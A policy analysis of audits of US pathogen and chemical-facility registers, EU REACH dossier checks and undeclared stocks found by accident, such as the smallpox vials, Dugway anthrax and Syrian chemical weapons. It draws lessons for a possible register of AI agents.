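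The programme published clear definitions in early 2017 and added "inactivation failure" to the form that November. In May 2018 it approved a procedure for analysing the reports, and GAO now marks all the recommendations from this review as implemented. The new field should make the counts more complete but harder to compare with earlier ones, because recorded failures could rise even as laboratories became safer. A register of AI agents could have the same gap if its form had fields for an agent's name and purpose but not, for example, for whether the agent can copy itself.

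### Inspecting one's own agency

In a 2017 review, GAO examined whether the inspectors were independent. CDC and APHIS both run registered laboratories, so each agency could end up inspecting its own. In 2003, CDC moved its inspectors to an office with no registered laboratories. Under a 2012 agreement, APHIS leads the inspections of CDC's laboratories, and a 2015 amendment put CDC in charge of inspecting the Agriculture Department's. APHIS nevertheless led at least three inspections of the department's laboratories later in 2015, and officials told GAO that they had overlooked the amendment. In Great Britain, an independent health and safety agency oversees laboratories that work with pathogens.

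GAO also consulted 18 experts and representatives of 18 laboratories, many of whom questioned how much time inspectors spend on inventories. The experts argued that counting vials does little to prevent theft, because someone could take a little from a vial and grow more elsewhere without changing the count. This matters even more for software, since copying an AI agent leaves the original unchanged. Other complaints were about trivial checks, such as matching "Rob" in one record to "Robert" in another. The programme had received no reports of theft since 2003, and the serious incidents of recent years were accidents.

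Staff shortages also slowed approvals. Laboratories told GAO that the programme took from a couple of weeks to more than a year to approve changes to a registration, and one said it had lost a grant while it waited. Such delays give researchers a reason to start work before the register shows it, although they should not make entries out of date if everyone waits for approval, as required. An operator who changes an AI agent's tools every week would have a much stronger reason not to wait.

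### Strains on one list and not the other

USDA OIG's *Controls Over Select Agents* (2021) is the most direct check of entries against a laboratory's records. The auditors chose 10 of the 34 laboratories then registered with APHIS, and compared one laboratory's own records with the programme's database. They found 15 strains only in the laboratory's records and 23 only in the database. Errors in both directions suggest an outdated or carelessly kept list more than concealment. The report does not give the number of strains that matched, so nobody can calculate an error rate, and one laboratory is too few to generalise from.

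The auditors wanted APHIS staff to review the database periodically. APHIS objected that only a physical inspection, together with a review of inventory records, could show whether the database was accurate. The auditors replied that the inspections did not include a step for checking strains. Comparing the database with the laboratory's records can reveal outdated entries, but finding a mistake that appears in both requires checking what is in the freezer.

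Inspectors had marked seven of the sampled laboratories as passing the check for complete records, including an accurate inventory, without noting how many vials they had counted or how they had chosen them. The auditors also found that APHIS had left 13 losses and three releases out of its reports to Congress for 2017 to 2019. Its officials did not count something as lost if the laboratory eventually found it.

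### Why the records were wrong

The auditors' explanations fit the four causes only roughly, because many of them concern the agencies.

| Audit | Explanation or circumstances | Nearest of the four causes |
|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG, 2004 | No formal inventory procedures or training | Did not know of the duty, which was partly unwritten |
| USDA OIG, 2005 | The agency did not compare its lists; one holder had a disused virus and another an unidentified strain | Probably did not know of the thing or the duty |
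| USDA OIG, 2006 | Laboratories did not report changes, or the agency did not enter them | Out of date |
| HHS OIG, 2006, and HHS OIG, 2008 | Incomplete records; no deeper reason given | Mostly poor upkeep, closest to out of date |
| USDA OIG, 2012 | Misleading website and hand-typed dates | Misread the duty, then out of date |
| GAO, 2016 | No field on the form and unclear definitions | Misread the definition |
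| GAO, 2017 | Inspectors not fully independent; checks not aimed at the highest risks | None; a weakness in checking |
| USDA OIG, 2021 | No controls to ensure that staff reviewed the laboratories' updates properly, and officials defined "loss" narrowly | Out of date, and misread the definition |

The table does not include concealment. Registered laboratories have already come forward, and they would lose their certificates and perhaps their funding if an inspector caught them lying. But these audits would also have trouble recognising concealment, because theft and careless record-keeping could both explain why two vials and the entry log are missing.

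The table also shows errors by the agency that keeps the register, a source that the four causes leave out. APHIS failed to enter changes that laboratories had reported, typed in wrong dates and published misleading instructions. Fining operators more would not have corrected these errors.

### What improved and what remains open

The clearest improvement is in clearances. In the 2012 audit, 11 people at four of seven laboratories had let theirs lapse, for up to 478 days. The 2021 audit found one person among 10 laboratories, whose clearance had lapsed for two months. APHIS attributes part of the change to software, telling the auditors that since May 2019 the database had automatically ended a person's access on the expiry date and had warned the laboratory 90, 45 and seven days beforehand. The software evidently did not work perfectly, because the 2021 audit's one lapse was in early 2020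 and the database still listed the person as having unrestricted access. Expiry dates are also easy for a computer to check, unlike the list of strains, which was still wrong.

Inventories probably improved after 2002. All 11 universities had inadequate procedures that year. Inventories were incomplete at three of 15 universities in 2004 and at three of the eight other laboratories in the 2008 report. But the rules changed between the visits, and auditors did not choose laboratories at random, so the figures do not establish a trend. Violations in general remained common. HHS OIG reported in 2017 that CDC's inspections from 2013 to 2015 had found at least one possible violation per laboratory, mostly in biosafety and security, though inspectors work through long checklists, which makes a possible violation easy to find.

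The programme continues under the 2002 law, and some of the auditors' recommendations are apparently still open. USDA OIG lists no open recommendations from its 2012 audit. It still lists a recommendation from its 2021 audit to define discoveries and losses in the regulations and specify when laboratories must report them, and another to have inspectors document why they marked an item as a pass. At the time of the 2021 audit, APHIS and the auditors had agreed on how to carry out only three of the 11 recommendations.

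### Laboratories that never registered

Apart from the 2005 comparison of notices and registrations, auditors picked the laboratories they visited from the register. They visited 10 of 75 registered laboratories, seven of 59, or 10 of 34. Such visits can show whether entries are correct and current, but they reveal little about what is missing from the register. They would not have found the smallpox vials that turned up in 2014 in a storage room on a government campus, and they would not find a laboratory operating without a licence.

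Two of the programme's routine forms can reveal an unregistered holder. A transfer request names the receiver, so an agency can see at once if the receiver is not on the register. An identification report can show that a listed pathogen was at a site where the register did not record it. Both depend on contact with someone who files the form, so a laboratory that keeps an old sample in its own freezer and never ships it or sends it for testing will not appear on either.

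## Audits of chemical registers

The audits of pathogen laboratories found many errors but could not show what share of entries was wrong, because the auditors had not chosen entries at random. In 2015 GAO sampled entries at random from a US register of sites that hold dangerous chemicals, so it could estimate an error rate for the whole register. The agency that kept the register later fixed the main fault and searched for sites that had never filed. The European Union has checked thousands of entries in its own register of chemicals, with a different method and worse results.

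### The Top-Screen form

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme began in 2007 and aimed to stop terrorists from stealing or releasing dangerous chemicals. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed 322 chemicals and set a threshold quantity for each. The threshold was 10,000 pounds for butane, which is flammable, and 15 pounds for oxygen difluoride, which a thief could use as a weapon. Any site that held a listed chemical in at least that quantity had to fill in an online form, the Top-Screen, with its name, location, chemicals and quantities. This requirement applied to universities, food manufacturers and warehouses as well as chemical plants. Public water systems and military sites were exempt, and in 2008 DHS postponed the deadline for farms until further notice.

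DHS used the forms to decide which sites needed closer attention. By 2015, about 37,000 sites had filed, and DHS had rated about 2,900 of them high-risk, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015). High-risk sites had to write a security plan and admit inspectors. The others had no further duties, so an operator could save money by appearing less dangerous.

Sites with chemicals that could escape as a toxic cloud also had to report a "Distance of Concern", meaning how far from the site the cloud could still cause serious injury or death after brief exposure. They calculated it by entering the chemical, the quantity and the type of terrain into RMP*Comp, an online calculator run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). DHS then used the distance to estimate how many people an attack would kill.

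DHS checked the distance only for sites that it had already rated high-risk. If a site understated its distance by enough to avoid that rating, nobody would check the figure.

### Recalculating the distance

GAO drew 475 sites at random from the 36,811 that had filed by January 2015. Of these, 91 had reported toxic chemicals above the threshold. For each one, the auditors entered the reported chemical, quantity and terrain into the same calculator, followed DHS's instructions, and compared the result with the distance on the form. They could do this from DHS's database without visiting any sites. They could not detect a false quantity this way, because they used the reported quantity in their own calculation.

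GAO then scaled the results up to the whole register. Its 95% confidence intervals, which show how far the sample might mislead, were wide:

| Sites in the whole register | Lower limit | Best estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| With toxic chemicals above the threshold | 6,409 | 7,749 | 9,092 |
| Misreported the distance | 2,798 | 4,173 | 5,822 |
| Understated the distance | 1,213 | 2,384 | 4,129 |
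| Possibly in the wrong risk category as a result | 2 | 85 | 543 |

The audit became known for finding that 44% of these sites had misreported the distance. That figure is a minimum, given in GAO's report as "at least 44 percent". It equals the lower limit for misreporting sites divided by the lower limit for all sites with toxic chemicals (2,798/6,409). Dividing the best estimates (4,173/7,749) gives 54%. The caveat soon disappeared, even at GAO, whose blog post *Chemical Security 20 Years after the Oklahoma City Bombing* (2015) gives the result simply as more than 2,700 of 6,400 sites.

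Dividing one lower limit by another gives about the right lower limit for the share here, though the method isn't usually valid. The estimates imply that 49 of the 91 sampled sites had misreported, and the standard formula gives a range of about 44% to 64% for the share.

GAO used the same cautious method for the direction of the errors and reported that about 43% of the misreporting sites had understated the distance. The best estimate is 57% of those sites, or 31% of all sites with toxic chemicals. One site with more than 200,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, a suffocating gas, reported a distance of 0.9 miles when the correct figure was at least 2.4 miles. The danger zone is a circle with this distance as its radius, so the site reported an area of about 2.5 square miles instead of at least 18.

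The other misreporting sites had overstated the distance, which could only have brought them more regulation. The estimates imply that 28 sites in the sample understated it and 21 overstated it, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. This near-even split suggests misunderstanding more than concealment, though a few sites may have deliberately chosen a low figure.

Few of the errors seem to have changed how DHS treated a site. DHS reran its risk calculation for the sampled sites and found one that might be in the wrong category, which corresponds to about 85 sites nationally. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single case, and its range is 2 to 543 sites. GAO also could not verify the result because it had no access to DHS's tool. Still, a register can have errors in half its entries for one field and lead to the wrong decision about only 1% of sites, because the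 decision also depends on other fields. Auditors of a register of AI agents would need to report both the rate of errors and the rate of wrong decisions.

### Two sets of instructions for one calculator

DHS officials told GAO that they did not check the distances because most sites with toxic chemicals would already know the calculator from reporting to the EPA. But the EPA was interested in accidents, so it let sites using the calculator take account of dikes, enclosures and drains that would contain a leak. DHS was interested in deliberate attacks and told sites to leave these barriers out.

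A site that copied its EPA figure onto the DHS form could therefore have understated the distance unintentionally, and experienced sites were the most likely to have an EPA figure to copy. GAO did not establish how many errors arose this way, and the conflict cannot explain the overstated distances. Of the four causes of under-reporting, this error is closest to misreading the definition, although the agencies had made the definition easy to misread.

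DHS could have found these errors without GAO's sample, because it had kept every site's chemical, quantity and terrain. One programmer could probably have recalculated all the distances and compared them with the reported ones.

### Letting the regulator do the calculation

DHS introduced a new Top-Screen in October 2016. Sites now reported the underlying facts, such as the quantity of each chemical and how they stored it, and DHS calculated the danger zone itself. Staff also began to review almost every form before DHS rated the site. The main exceptions were first-time forms that listed no chemicals and forms from sites that had shown they no longer held any.

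DHS started with the sites that could cause the greatest harm, and identified 158 of them from the old forms. GAO recorded that 156 of these had filed again by May 2017 and that staff had reviewed 145 of the new forms. The reviewers looked for doubtful details, such as an unlikely storage temperature or pressure, and contacted the site when they found one.

Three years after the first audit, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) confirmed that DHS had carried out its recommendations on the distance. By February 2018, DHS staff had rejected 1,956 forms from 1,799 sites, or about one in 16 of the 29,195 sites assessed under the new system. Common mistakes included wrong flammability ratings and missing details about packaging. Reviewers can catch such errors because the form looks odd, but they would probably miss a false quantity that looks normal.

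In the reassessment, DHS rated 3,500 of the 29,195 sites as high-risk, including 889 that were already on the register but had not previously had that rating. Another 430 sites lost the high-risk rating. The 889 new ratings cannot all be attributed to the new form, because DHS had also changed how it estimated deaths and where it assumed people lived, and some sites now held different chemicals. GAO gave no breakdown by cause.

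The repair works only when the regulator can derive the value from simpler facts that operators are able to report correctly. It removes mistakes in arithmetic and interpretation, but operators still supply the facts. A mistake by the regulator also affects every entry, though it is easy to correct everywhere at once. In late 2012, DHS discovered that its own risk calculation ignored population density for about 150 sites in places such as Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

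Designers of a register of AI agents could apply the same idea to risk ratings. Operators could report which tools an agent can use, how much money it may spend and whether a person approves its actions, rather than whether it is "high-risk". Officials could then calculate the rating from those answers. If the definition of high risk changed, they could recalculate every rating without asking operators to file again.

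### What inspections found

DHS also inspected high-risk sites, and the two GAO audits give very different impressions of the results. In 2015, GAO read 69 inspection reports and found that 34 of the sites had missed at least one deadline for a security measure they had promised. In 2018, it reported that DHS had carried out 3,553 inspections since 2014, declared a site non-compliant in fewer than 1% of them, and issued two orders for corrective action.

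Sites may well have improved, because DHS had started to help them prepare, but the figures also measure different things. GAO's 2015 analysis counted a site that missed a deadline as a failure, whereas DHS's practice was to work with such a site until it complied, without issuing an order. Heyes's warning that agencies tend to treat firms as compliant until proven otherwise applies here too.

DHS rarely imposed penalties. From fiscal year 2015 to the 2018 audit, it fined four high-risk sites a total of $38,691.88, though the law allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day. Only two of the five orders involved a failure to file a Top-Screen. Most of the 37,000 sites had filed by the end of 2009 anyway, which fits Harrington's observation that many firms obey rules even when there is little enforcement.

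### Searching for sites that never filed

GAO's random sample came from the register, so it could not reveal missing sites. DHS looked for those by cross-matching, which means comparing the register with a list kept by someone else. In 2013 it compared its own records with those of the EPA and wrote to about 3,300 sites that appeared to have missed the Top-Screen. GAO's figures show what became of them:

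| Outcome | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had already filed | 1,571 | 47% |
| Had to file as a result of the letter | 1,056 | 31% |
| Said they were exempt | 361 | 11% |
| Had closed, changed owner or otherwise no longer matched the EPA's data | 244 | 7% |
| Said they intended to file | 67 | 2% |
| Did not reply, did not receive the letter or asked for help | 63 | 2% |

Nearly half the letters went to sites that had done nothing wrong. The EPA and DHS recorded different details, so staff had to compare spreadsheets by hand and often failed to recognise the same site in both. DHS could have avoided most of these letters if each site had a common identification number.

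The search was a productive way to make the register more complete. According to GAO, 2,459 sites filed their first Top-Screen between the start of 2013 and April 2015. The 1,056 sites found by matching would account for about 43% of these.

DHS officials were less impressed, because they had rated only 24 of the 1,056 new sites (2.3%) high-risk. They were still assessing another 44, but even if all of those had been high-risk, the share would have been 6.4%, compared with about 8% for the whole register. DHS had sent about 140 letters for each high-risk site it found. It began to review which kinds of matching were worth the effort, and hired a company to test whether supply-chain records could identify missing sites.

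DHS officials had said they believed the register covered most sites but did not know how many were missing. The match had a low yield, and it suggests that the missing sites were mostly ordinary ones whose managers had not realised they had to file, as Brehm and Hamilton found for small facilities in Minnesota. It is less reassuring about deliberate evasion, because DHS could match only sites that had already reported to the EPA.

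DHS also asked all 50 states for lists of chemical sites, and 14 sent them. Some of the others replied that the information was already public, while others refused or did not answer. California later supplied details of more than 46,000 sites, more than the entire federal register. Anderson (2019), in *Key GAO Findings and Recommendations (2012-2019)*, reported that by June 2018 DHS was reviewing 43 lists from 34 states.

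### Why two lists of the same sites disagree

GAO's earlier audit *Chemical Safety* (May 2014) showed how hard such lists are to compare. It examined records of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode. In Alabama, 91 sites were on the state's list or the DHS register. Of these, 71 were on the DHS register, 57 were on the state's list, and only 37 were on both. In Texas, 189 sites were on the DHS register or at least one of two state lists. Of these, 52 were on the DHS register, and only 17 were on all three.

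The figures of 78% for Alabama and 28% for Texas are not reliable measures of DHS's coverage, because the lists had different rules. The state lists drawn up under federal emergency planning law generally had a threshold of 10,000 pounds. DHS's threshold for fertiliser was 2,000 pounds, and it counted only what was in transportable containers. A second Texas list, kept by the state chemist, had no minimum. A site on one list could therefore be correctly left off another.

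DHS had itself compared its register with Texas state data after a fertiliser plant exploded in the town of West in 2013. The plant had reported its stock to the state but not to DHS. After the comparison, DHS wrote to 106 other sites that might have failed to file. Many replied that they held no ammonium nitrate or did not meet the criteria for reporting.

GAO also checked customs records and found about 100 companies that had imported or exported a form of ammonium nitrate that might need reporting but had not filed with DHS. The records did not give the exact composition, so GAO could not tell whether these companies had broken the rules. DHS said the same company could also appear under different names and addresses because different employees filled in the forms, they drew the site's boundary differently, or the company had since reorganised.

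All of these problems would be worse for AI agents, which have no street address. If a cloud company's records listed an agent by account number and the register listed it by product name, an investigator could not match the two. Operators would have to enter the identifiers that outside companies already use, and the register would have to define a single agent the same way as the list it was compared with.

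### After the law lapsed

The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to renew it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate (Axios, 2023). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS then running the programme, says in *Industry Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Resources* that it can no longer inspect sites or require them to report their chemicals.

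Congress has not restored the programme. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, found that CISA cannot collect the information it needs to identify high-risk sites. GAO wanted to analyse the programme's old inspection and enforcement records, but judged them unreliable because CISA no longer maintains them in a way that ensures their quality. CISA's active chemical security staff fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment* (2026), the 2026 budget proposal would have ended ChemLock, the voluntary advice service that remained. GAO found that CISA still offers some training but has cut most of ChemLock's on-site assessments.

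The old register has therefore become less accurate every month since July 2023, as sites have opened, closed and changed their stocks, and nobody can measure by how much.

### Missing safety data in Europe

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, requires companies that make or import a tonne or more of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The registration includes a dossier of data on the substance's hazards and safe use. Larger quantities require more data, including results from long animal studies. Companies that register the same substance are supposed to file jointly and share these data.

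The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) issues a registration number once a dossier is complete, but by law this first check must not assess the quality of the data. Scientists assess quality in a separate "compliance check" of selected dossiers and order companies to supply whatever is missing. In 2016 ECHA made 183 checks and asked for more data in 168 of them, or about 92%, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). In 2017 it checked 222 dossiers and asked for more data in 151 cases, or 68%, as the Food Packaging Forum reported. The missing data were usually studies of harm to unborn children, fertility, genes and aquatic life.

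ECHA mostly checks dossiers that it has a reason to worry about, and in 2017 most of them covered substances of potential concern. Its percentages therefore don't apply to the whole register, and the fall from 92% to 68% doesn't prove that dossiers improved. GAO's 54% comes from a random sample, so it applies to the whole register it was drawn from.

British figures show how much the choice of dossiers may matter. Britain has run its own version of REACH since leaving the EU's system in 2021. By the end of 2025 its regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, had checked 51 of the 116 dossiers for new substances, according to its report *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*. Forty passed and 11, or 22%, needed more data. The British figures cover only new substances, so the gap between 22% and 68% cannot be put down to selection alone.

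Companies leave data out partly because the missing studies are often expensive and a company can trade for years before anyone reads its dossier closely. But the law also allows companies to test on vertebrate animals only as a last resort, and lets them argue that a test is unnecessary, for example because results for a similar chemical also apply. The British regulator requests data both when a required study is missing and when such an argument is inadequate. A weak argument may be an honest misjudgement, and it is at least visible in the dossier, unlike an AI agent that its operator has left off a register.

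DHS's repair would not help here, because ECHA cannot calculate the result of an experiment that nobody has done. In 2020 the EU instead raised the minimum share of dossiers that ECHA must check from 5% to 20%. Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025) reports that ECHA had checked 15,500 registrations by the end of 2024, or 23% of the total, including 34% of those for substances registered at 100 tonnes or more a year. In 2024, 313 checks covered almost 2,000 registrations, because one check can apply to every company in a joint filing.

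The 2025 checks covered fewer dossiers, nearly 1,200, according to the consultancy CIRS Group. ECHA also looked at 13 dossiers from companies that had left a joint filing to submit their own, and found almost all of them non-compliant. Leaving a joint filing is a useful warning sign that is easy to monitor, though 13 hand-picked dossiers are too few to establish a general rate.

More checks appear to have helped. ECHA's latest five-year review found that dossier quality had improved, but many substances still await a full evaluation, according to Transition Pathways' *Sectorial reports*. The review also criticised companies for not updating their registrations in time (*ECHA report shows continued progress in implementing REACH and CLP*, 2026). Compliance checks do little to fix this, because companies must themselves report when they increase output or learn of a new hazard.

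Checks of dossiers also do not find companies that never registered, so national inspectors have to examine goods to find them. In one project, inspectors made 2,603 targeted checks on imports. Transition Pathways reports that they recommended informing importers of their duties before the goods arrive.

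## Undeclared stocks found by accident or by inspectors

Much of the evidence about entries missing from registers comes from undeclared stocks that people found, often while doing something else.

| What was missing | Time missing | How it came to light | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox vials on a US government campus | 11 years | A researcher cleared out a cold room | Did not know of the thing |
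| Live anthrax sent out as dead from Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | Up to 11 years | A customer tested a shipment | Did not know of the thing |
| Fertiliser depot in West, Texas | About 5 years | It exploded | Probably did not know of the duty |
| Laboratory in Reedley, California | Unclear | A city officer noticed a garden hose | Concealment |
| Samples in a Las Vegas house | About 2 years | Visitors fell ill | Probably concealment |
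| Libyan shells filled with mustard gas | About 7 years | A new government reported them | Concealment |
| Syrian chemical bombs and rockets | More than 12 years | Inspectors searched after a change of government | Concealment |

### Smallpox in a shared cold room

On 1 July 2014, a Food and Drug Administration researcher was clearing out a cold room on the Maryland campus of the National Institutes of Health before his laboratory moved. He opened 12 cardboard boxes and found 327 glass vials with labels dated from 1946 to 1964. Six contained variola, the virus that causes smallpox, and tests showed that the virus in at least two of them was still alive. By international agreement, only one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia may keep the virus. The vials should have been on the select agent register since 2003.

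The researcher used the room daily and had seen the boxes on the shelf since 1992, according to a House committee staff memo reprinted in NIH's *Draft Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel Supplement to Appendices E F*. The memo and a CDC investigation in the same collection describe several missed chances to find them. The notice of possession that laboratories had to send in 2002 listed smallpox by name, but neither agency reported any. In 2011, safety inspectors saw cardboard in the cold room and asked for it to be removed because it encourages mould. A year later they recorded no cardboard there, although the researcher said the boxes had never left.

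The boxes could also have been found in 2012, after NIH discovered unregistered anthrax and required every lead researcher on the campus to sign a statement that they had searched their laboratory space and found no unregistered pathogens. An FDA researcher from the building later told the committee that he had checked only his own materials. The boxes belonged to nobody, so every researcher could sign in good faith without checking them.

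An FDA review (2016) found that no single person was responsible for the room's contents. The agency had also not made a complete inventory when smallpox was eradicated or when the registration rules took effect. The FDA now requires a named person to be responsible for every unit that stores hazardous material, and departing scientists must hand over or destroy their samples. Companies could apply the same rules to AI agents, which may keep running after the employee who set them up has left.

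The 2012 anthrax was discovered more deliberately. In October 2011, a CDC inspector preparing to visit an NIH laboratory in Montana noticed publications suggesting that a researcher had experimented with antibiotic-resistant plague bacteria. The researcher had received the bacteria in 2007 without approval. NIH retrained its registered researchers, two of whom disclosed unauthorised work with anthrax during the training. A search of the refrigerators and freezers their laboratory used then found more anthrax in three unregistered places. The inspector had in effect checked the register against the scientific literature, where the researcher had described work he had not reported.

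But NIH at first looked only for anthrax, and only in places connected with registered researchers. It searched the whole campus after the smallpox discovery and found improperly stored botulinum toxin, plague and ricin.

NIH also made errors in entries it filed. Around 2003 it registered some sealed envelopes, unopened since 1960, by copying their labels. When staff opened them in 2008 to prepare for an audit, one contained seven more vials than its label listed.

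### Live anthrax with a death certificate

The Army's Dugway laboratory irradiated anthrax bacteria to kill them, then supplied them to laboratories developing defences against biological weapons. Those laboratories had no reason to register the anthrax, because the Army had certified it dead. In May 2015 a commercial laboratory in Maryland tested a shipment and found live bacteria, according to PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax*.

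Dugway had produced 86 batches of anthrax since 2004 and issued a "death certificate" for each, according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015). It still had 33 of them, and a new test found live spores in 17. Nobody could retest the other 53. GAO counted 575 live shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors. Only 88 of these received the anthrax directly, and GAO classed the other 106 as secondary recipients. A complete list of Dugway's customers would therefore have included fewer than half of the holders.

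The rules required a laboratory to register if it possessed even one live spore. The Army's investigators pointed out that the only way to prove there are none is to test the whole batch, which leaves nothing to use. Suppose a batch contains ten live spores, scattered at random, and the laboratory tests 5% of it. Each spore has a 95% chance of being in the untested part, so the chance that the test misses all ten is:

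0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

The batch would pass about 60% of the time. The investigators also thought that spores damaged by radiation might later repair themselves, so a correct test result could become wrong.

The receivers clearly did not know they had live anthrax, but the cause at Dugway is less clear. Investigators found that some staff had manipulated or carelessly produced documents used to certify that the anthrax was dead, but they could not attribute the live shipments to any person or single failure. Earlier inspections had missed the problem partly because laboratories knew when inspectors were coming, prepared extensively and cut back their work. Inspectors also read the written procedures but did not review how the laboratory produced its batches. A customer found the live anthrax by testing the product. An AI agent that its operator wrongly believes is switched off would pose a similar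 problem, because the operator would honestly report that the agent no longer exists.

### A depot known to one agency and not another

On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, detonated the ammonium nitrate stored there, killing 15 people and injuring more than 200. The company had told the state that it held up to 270 tons of the fertiliser, and it had reported its ammonia to the EPA. But it had never filed a Top-Screen form with DHS, although the first forms were due in early 2008.

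Judging from the company's other filings, the managers most likely did not know about the federal duty to report or thought it did not apply to them. A company trying to hide its stock would hardly have reported it to the state. DHS could have found the depot before the explosion by comparing its own register with the Texas list, as it did afterwards.

### Reedley and Las Vegas

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, who enforced building rules in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found people in white coats, freezers, thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's report *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*. The companies running the site had no laboratory licence and had not registered as producers of medical waste. Their operator, Jia Bei Zhu, was living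 under a false name and had moved the business from a similar illegal laboratory in Fresno.

Zhu was evidently hiding, but it is less clear that the laboratory belonged on the select agent register. The CDC listed at least 20 infectious agents at the site, including HIV and tuberculosis, which are not select agents. One freezer was labelled "Ebola", which is a select agent. The CDC maintained that there was "no evidence" of select agents, according to a passage of the House report quoted by Legal Insurrection (2023). The committee criticised the CDC for refusing to test the vials, and the CDC told Newsweek that it "strongly disputes" the criticism. Officials have since destroyed the material, so it can no longer be tested.

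Howell (2026) explains in *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* that US rules on other pathogens generally apply only to federally funded research, although about a quarter of the country's pathogen research is private. On the CDC's account, then, the Reedley lab fell outside what the register covers, and even perfect enforcement would not have added it.

At a trial in May 2026, Zhu was convicted of conspiracy, selling more than a million false COVID-19 tests and lying to the FDA. ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) reports that none of the convictions concerned the pathogens. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reports that in October his lawyers asked for a new trial and the court moved the sentencing to 14 December.

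Early in 2026, officials found a second suspected laboratory in a Las Vegas house that Zhu owned. Howell writes that several visitors had reported becoming "deathly ill" there. Slides from the Nevada Office of Emergency Management show that items had arrived at the house in late 2023, the year of Zhu's arrest. Think Global Health's *Biosecurity's Blind Spot* reports that the garage contained more than 1,200 samples, most too degraded to identify after long storage at room temperature. Zhu's lawyer told the Associated Press (2026) that Zhu was not involved in any laboratory at the house and had been in federal custody for three years.

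Reedley's city manager said that anyone searching records on Google could have made the connection to the second site, according to the Fresno Bee's *A biolab was found in Vegas* (2026). Howell adds that Zhu and his associates had bought pathogens from accredited US suppliers. If those suppliers had been required to report sales, their reports could have exposed the laboratory even if Zhu had never filled in a form. The equivalent for AI agents would be a report from the company that supplies the underlying model.

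### Libya and Syria

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their stocks to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit the declared sites and verify the destruction of the weapons. Any member can request a surprise inspection of an undeclared site in another member state, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government reported several hundred shells and bombs already filled with it. Inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012. They had missed these weapons during years of work in Libya because they checked the sites and quantities that Libya had declared.

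Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve gas attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The OPCW, which enforces the treaty, doubted the declaration and in 2014 set up a team to examine it. The team interviewed Syrian officials, reviewed records and took samples at declared sites. Some samples contained traces of chemicals that did not match what Syria had said about its activities there. Syria amended its declaration about 20 times, but by 2024 the team had resolved only seven of the 26 issues it had raised.

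These methods could show that the declaration was inconsistent, but they could not locate the missing weapons without access to undeclared sites. Access improved after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In October 2025, the OPCW's council adopted a decision to speed up the on-site destruction of any remaining weapons (OPCW, 2026). In May 2026, inspectors searched several "high-priority undeclared locations" with the new government's support. They found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with thousands of pages of documents, according to a report carried by Space War. *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta.

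Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the find confirmed what the organisation had repeatedly assessed since 2014, that the former government had withheld information (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*). Syria's new leaders have a political interest in exposing their predecessors, but the inspectors had doubts a decade before those leaders took power, so concealment is better established here than in any of the other cases.

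Syria's file was still open in late 2026. Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the undeclared bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). This was the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). On 26 November the state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

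### Declarations that nobody inspects

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Its members agreed in the late 1980s to exchange yearly declarations, which now cover high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, defence research and past weapons programmes. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

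Until about 2020, fewer than half of the members filed a declaration in any year. In 2021 about half did, roughly 90 of 183. The share of members that file does not show how much of the relevant activity is declared, because a country may file but leave out a secret laboratory, or may have little to report and not file.

The Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme while it was a member of the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a weapons accident but had no inspectors to send. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain and described it, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme. In Syria, by contrast, inspectors could put specific questions to the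 government and record which answers did not fit the evidence.

### What the cases can and cannot establish

A single find disproves a claim that a register is complete, and the details often show why the entry was missing. The smallpox case, for example, shows that asking people to declare their own materials misses those that nobody owns.

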